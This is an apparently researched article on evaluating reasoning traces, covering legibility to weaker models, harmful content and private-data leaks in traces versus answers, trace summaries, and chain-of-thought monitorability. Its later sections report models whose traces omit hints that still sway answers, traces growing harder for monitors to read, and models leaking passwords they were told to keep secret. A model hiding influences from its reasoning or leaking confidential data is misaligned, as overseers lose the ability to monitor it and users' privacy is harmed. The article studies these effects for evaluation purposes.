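In mathematics, models that backtracked more tended to write traces that were easier for a weaker reader to follow, but there was little relationship on GPQA or the LSAT. Roytburg and colleagues had a language model count the steps where each trace changed course, and published the counts alongside transfer utility. From their figures, the rank correlation between the two across the 12 models is about 0.70 on MATH, 0.11 on GPQA and −0.15 on the LSAT.

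The result for mathematics may be another effect of length, since a longer trace has more room for both backtracking and useful steps. Individual models vary a lot. On MATH, Qwen3-8B backtracked 6.3 times per trace and had a transfer utility of 43%, while OpenReasoning-32B backtracked 1.8 times and reached 58%. These results are compatible with Feng and colleagues' finding that models do better after someone deletes a failed branch. That experiment changed a single trace, while these figures compare models that differ in many ways.

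#### Finding mistakes

The researchers also asked small models to judge whether complete traces were correct. On MATH problems that most of the 12 models had failed, Phi-3-Mini caught 73% of Kimi-K2-Thinking's wrong traces but only 35% of gpt-oss-120B's. More generally, when Phi-3-Mini judged a MATH trace to be wrong, that judgment was more often correct if the trace came from a model with higher transfer utility, with a rank correlation of about 0.9.

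On GPQA, this relationship disappeared after the researchers accounted for length, and Phi-3-Mini's judgments were only slightly better than chance. A clearly written trace lets a weak model check arithmetic, but the model still needs scientific knowledge to spot a false fact. All the readers were models, so the study doesn't show which traces people find easiest to follow.

Process reward models don't seem to measure how legible a trace is to weaker models. Scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B had almost no correlation with transfer utility, so training on such scores probably doesn't make traces easier for those models to use.

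### Harmful content

Early studies of reasoning models found more harmful content in traces than in final answers. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports this for DeepSeek's R1 models on four sets of harmful requests. *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports the same for a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, whose traces were unsafe in 80% of cases and whose answers were unsafe in 71%.

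*Think in Safety* (2025) tested models that take images as input and found the opposite, that their answers were unsafe more often than their traces. The table compares two of these models with the distilled one. The tests used different requests, so only the trace and answer figures within the same row can be compared.

| Model | Unsafe traces | Unsafe answers | Only the trace unsafe | Only the answer unsafe |
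|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 80% | 71% | 17% | 8% |
| R1-Onevision | 57% | 72% | 14% | 29% |
| LLaVA-CoT | 61% | 85% | 6% | 30% |

The totals understate how often the trace and the answer disagree. For the distilled model, the totals differ by 9 points, but in 25% of cases either the trace or the answer was unsafe while the other was safe. An evaluator who scored only the traces would have wrongly flagged 17% of the answers as unsafe and missed another 8% that were harmful.

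Results from 2026 are also mixed. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) scored four models on 1,000 harmful prompts and found that most traces stayed safe. When a trace became harmful, the answer usually became more harmful too. But *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark that covers both texts, gives an example in which Qwen3-8B's trace describes ways to get around a drug test and its answer then refuses the request. *Safety Context Injection* (2026) found cases in which DeepSeek-R1's answer was more toxic than its trace. Since either text can be the more harmful one, an evaluator can't adjust a score for one to estimate the other.

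Even when the trace and the answer are both safe, the reasoning in the trace may not have caused the refusal. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) measured how clearly a model's activations separated responses that ended in refusal from those that ended in compliance. The separation was strong at the first token of the trace, weakened in the middle and recovered towards the end. Models may therefore lean towards refusing or complying before they write any reasoning.

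### Private information

Studies usually find that traces leak private information that the answers don't. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) tested models that had access to confidential records. Depending on the model, 3% to 49% of complete replies revealed protected information only in the trace.

Turning on reasoning can reduce leaks in a model's answers while increasing leaks overall. Qwen3 8B leaked protected information in 55% of its answers without reasoning and 42% with it. But with reasoning on, 65% of its replies contained a leak in the trace, the answer, or both, so about 23% leaked only in the trace. Olmo 3.1 32B Think rarely leaked information in its answers, yet half of its replies exposed records when the trace was included. Instructing the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference.

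*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) found a similar pattern in models that combine information from several tools. A leak here could be a sensitive conclusion that no single tool had provided. When reasoning was turned on, the average share of answers that leaked fell from 89.4% to 81.4%, but some traces contained sensitive conclusions that the answers left out. The researchers suggest that reasoning makes models better at piecing together private facts and more careful about what they tell the user.

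A leak in the trace doesn't always cause a leak in the answer. For *Leaky Thoughts* (2025), annotators examined 100 leaks in traces and 100 in answers. Models tended to reuse private data freely in their traces, despite instructions to be discreet. Leaks in answers had more varied causes. In about 11% of them, for example, the model assumed it could share the information because someone had asked for it. Keeping private data out of the trace may therefore not be enough to keep it out of the answer.

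The harm from a trace-only leak depends on who can read the trace. The leak may do little harm if the provider keeps the trace hidden, but developers who run an open-weight model can end up with personal data in their logs. A privacy test should report leaks in the trace and in the answer separately, so that developers can count the ones that matter for their product.

### Summaries in place of traces

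For many closed models, evaluators can read only a summary of the trace, and there is little public evidence about how accurate these summaries are. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that Claude's summaries are about a fifth as long as the traces. It also compares 33 Claude and OpenAI traces with their summaries and finds flaws consistent with a weaker model having written the summaries. The sample is too small to estimate how often summaries are misleading, and it covers only mathematics problems.

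Summaries of reasoning traces can reveal things that the answer omits. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025) gave models a password and told them not to reveal it. Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never leaked the password in its answers, but the summaries often did. A mention in a summary is useful evidence, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence because summaries leave details out.

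Some researchers don't score summaries. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of 22 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, evaluators judged only the final legal assessments. They considered OpenAI's summaries unreliable because these were often empty and might not match the reasoning. Roytburg and colleagues left closed models out of their comparison because a summary written afterwards isn't comparable with a working trace.

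When a model's trace is hidden, an evaluator can ask the model to write out its reasoning in the answer, but this is a poor substitute for the trace. *The Monitorability Gap Between Reasoning in Thinking and Reasoning in the Output* found systematic differences between the two in six models, including in how the models check their work and backtrack. For some models, one or two features were enough to tell the two kinds of text apart with over 90% accuracy. Reasoning written for the reader is still worth judging as an explanation.

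### Should developers clean up traces?

Evaluators can learn from much of what makes a trace tedious to read. An abandoned branch shows which assumption the model tried, and an expression of doubt can help them find a weak step.

There are still good reasons to make traces more readable, as DeepSeek's team did for R1. A trace that nobody can follow isn't much use as evidence. Roytburg and colleagues suggest rewarding models for legibility as well as correctness, so that weaker models can supervise stronger ones. This is a different aim from making traces tidy. Their measure tends to favour long traces, so rewarding it would probably lead models to write down more of their reasoning.

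In *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, OpenAI calls on researchers across the industry to keep reasoning traces monitorable for as long as possible. A trace is monitorable if someone can use it to work out relevant facts about the model's behaviour. OpenAI tests this by having a second model answer questions about what the first one did, such as whether a hint changed its answer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), monitors that can read the trace do substantially better in these tests than monitors that see only actions and final outputs, and longer traces generally make monitoring easier.

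In documents from September 2026, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra writes shorter, less informative traces than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These traces are also harder to monitor, although evaluators can learn more than before from the model's actions and answers alone. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct reward on the content of the traces, so evidence can apparently disappear from traces even when no one deliberately tries to remove it.

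OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls preserving monitorability a core goal of the company's research. Tomek Korbak, then on OpenAI's technical staff, wrote in a post that The Stack quoted that monitoring traces "has no good substitute now".

*Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* points out that a trace can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if it leaves out factors needed to solve the task. Training for brevity might cause such omissions. NeuronFeed's *Length penalties in AI reasoning models reduce transparency* describes an experiment in which shorter traces mentioned misleading hints 7 to 35 points less often, though the hints still influenced the answers almost as much. This second-hand account is only weak support, but the same thing could happen with any reward that favours short traces without checking what they omit.

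The two sides disagree less if developers keep the original trace and write a separate, more readable version. Users can then read the final answer or a summary, while evaluators can go back to the trace. Software can also make a trace easier to read without changing it. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) presents ReasonDiag, a tool that checks individual steps and shows which earlier steps they depend on. The tool can also work with a detailed summary, but it then shows less detail than it would with a full trace.

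Rewriting a copy of the trace is much safer than training the model to write a cleaner one, because a developer who discards a bad copy still has the original, while reasoning that the model never wrote down can't be recovered. Private information is a reason to restrict access to the original, or to remove names and other personal details from stored copies. A developer can do this without removing the mistakes, doubts and abandoned attempts that an evaluator wants to see.
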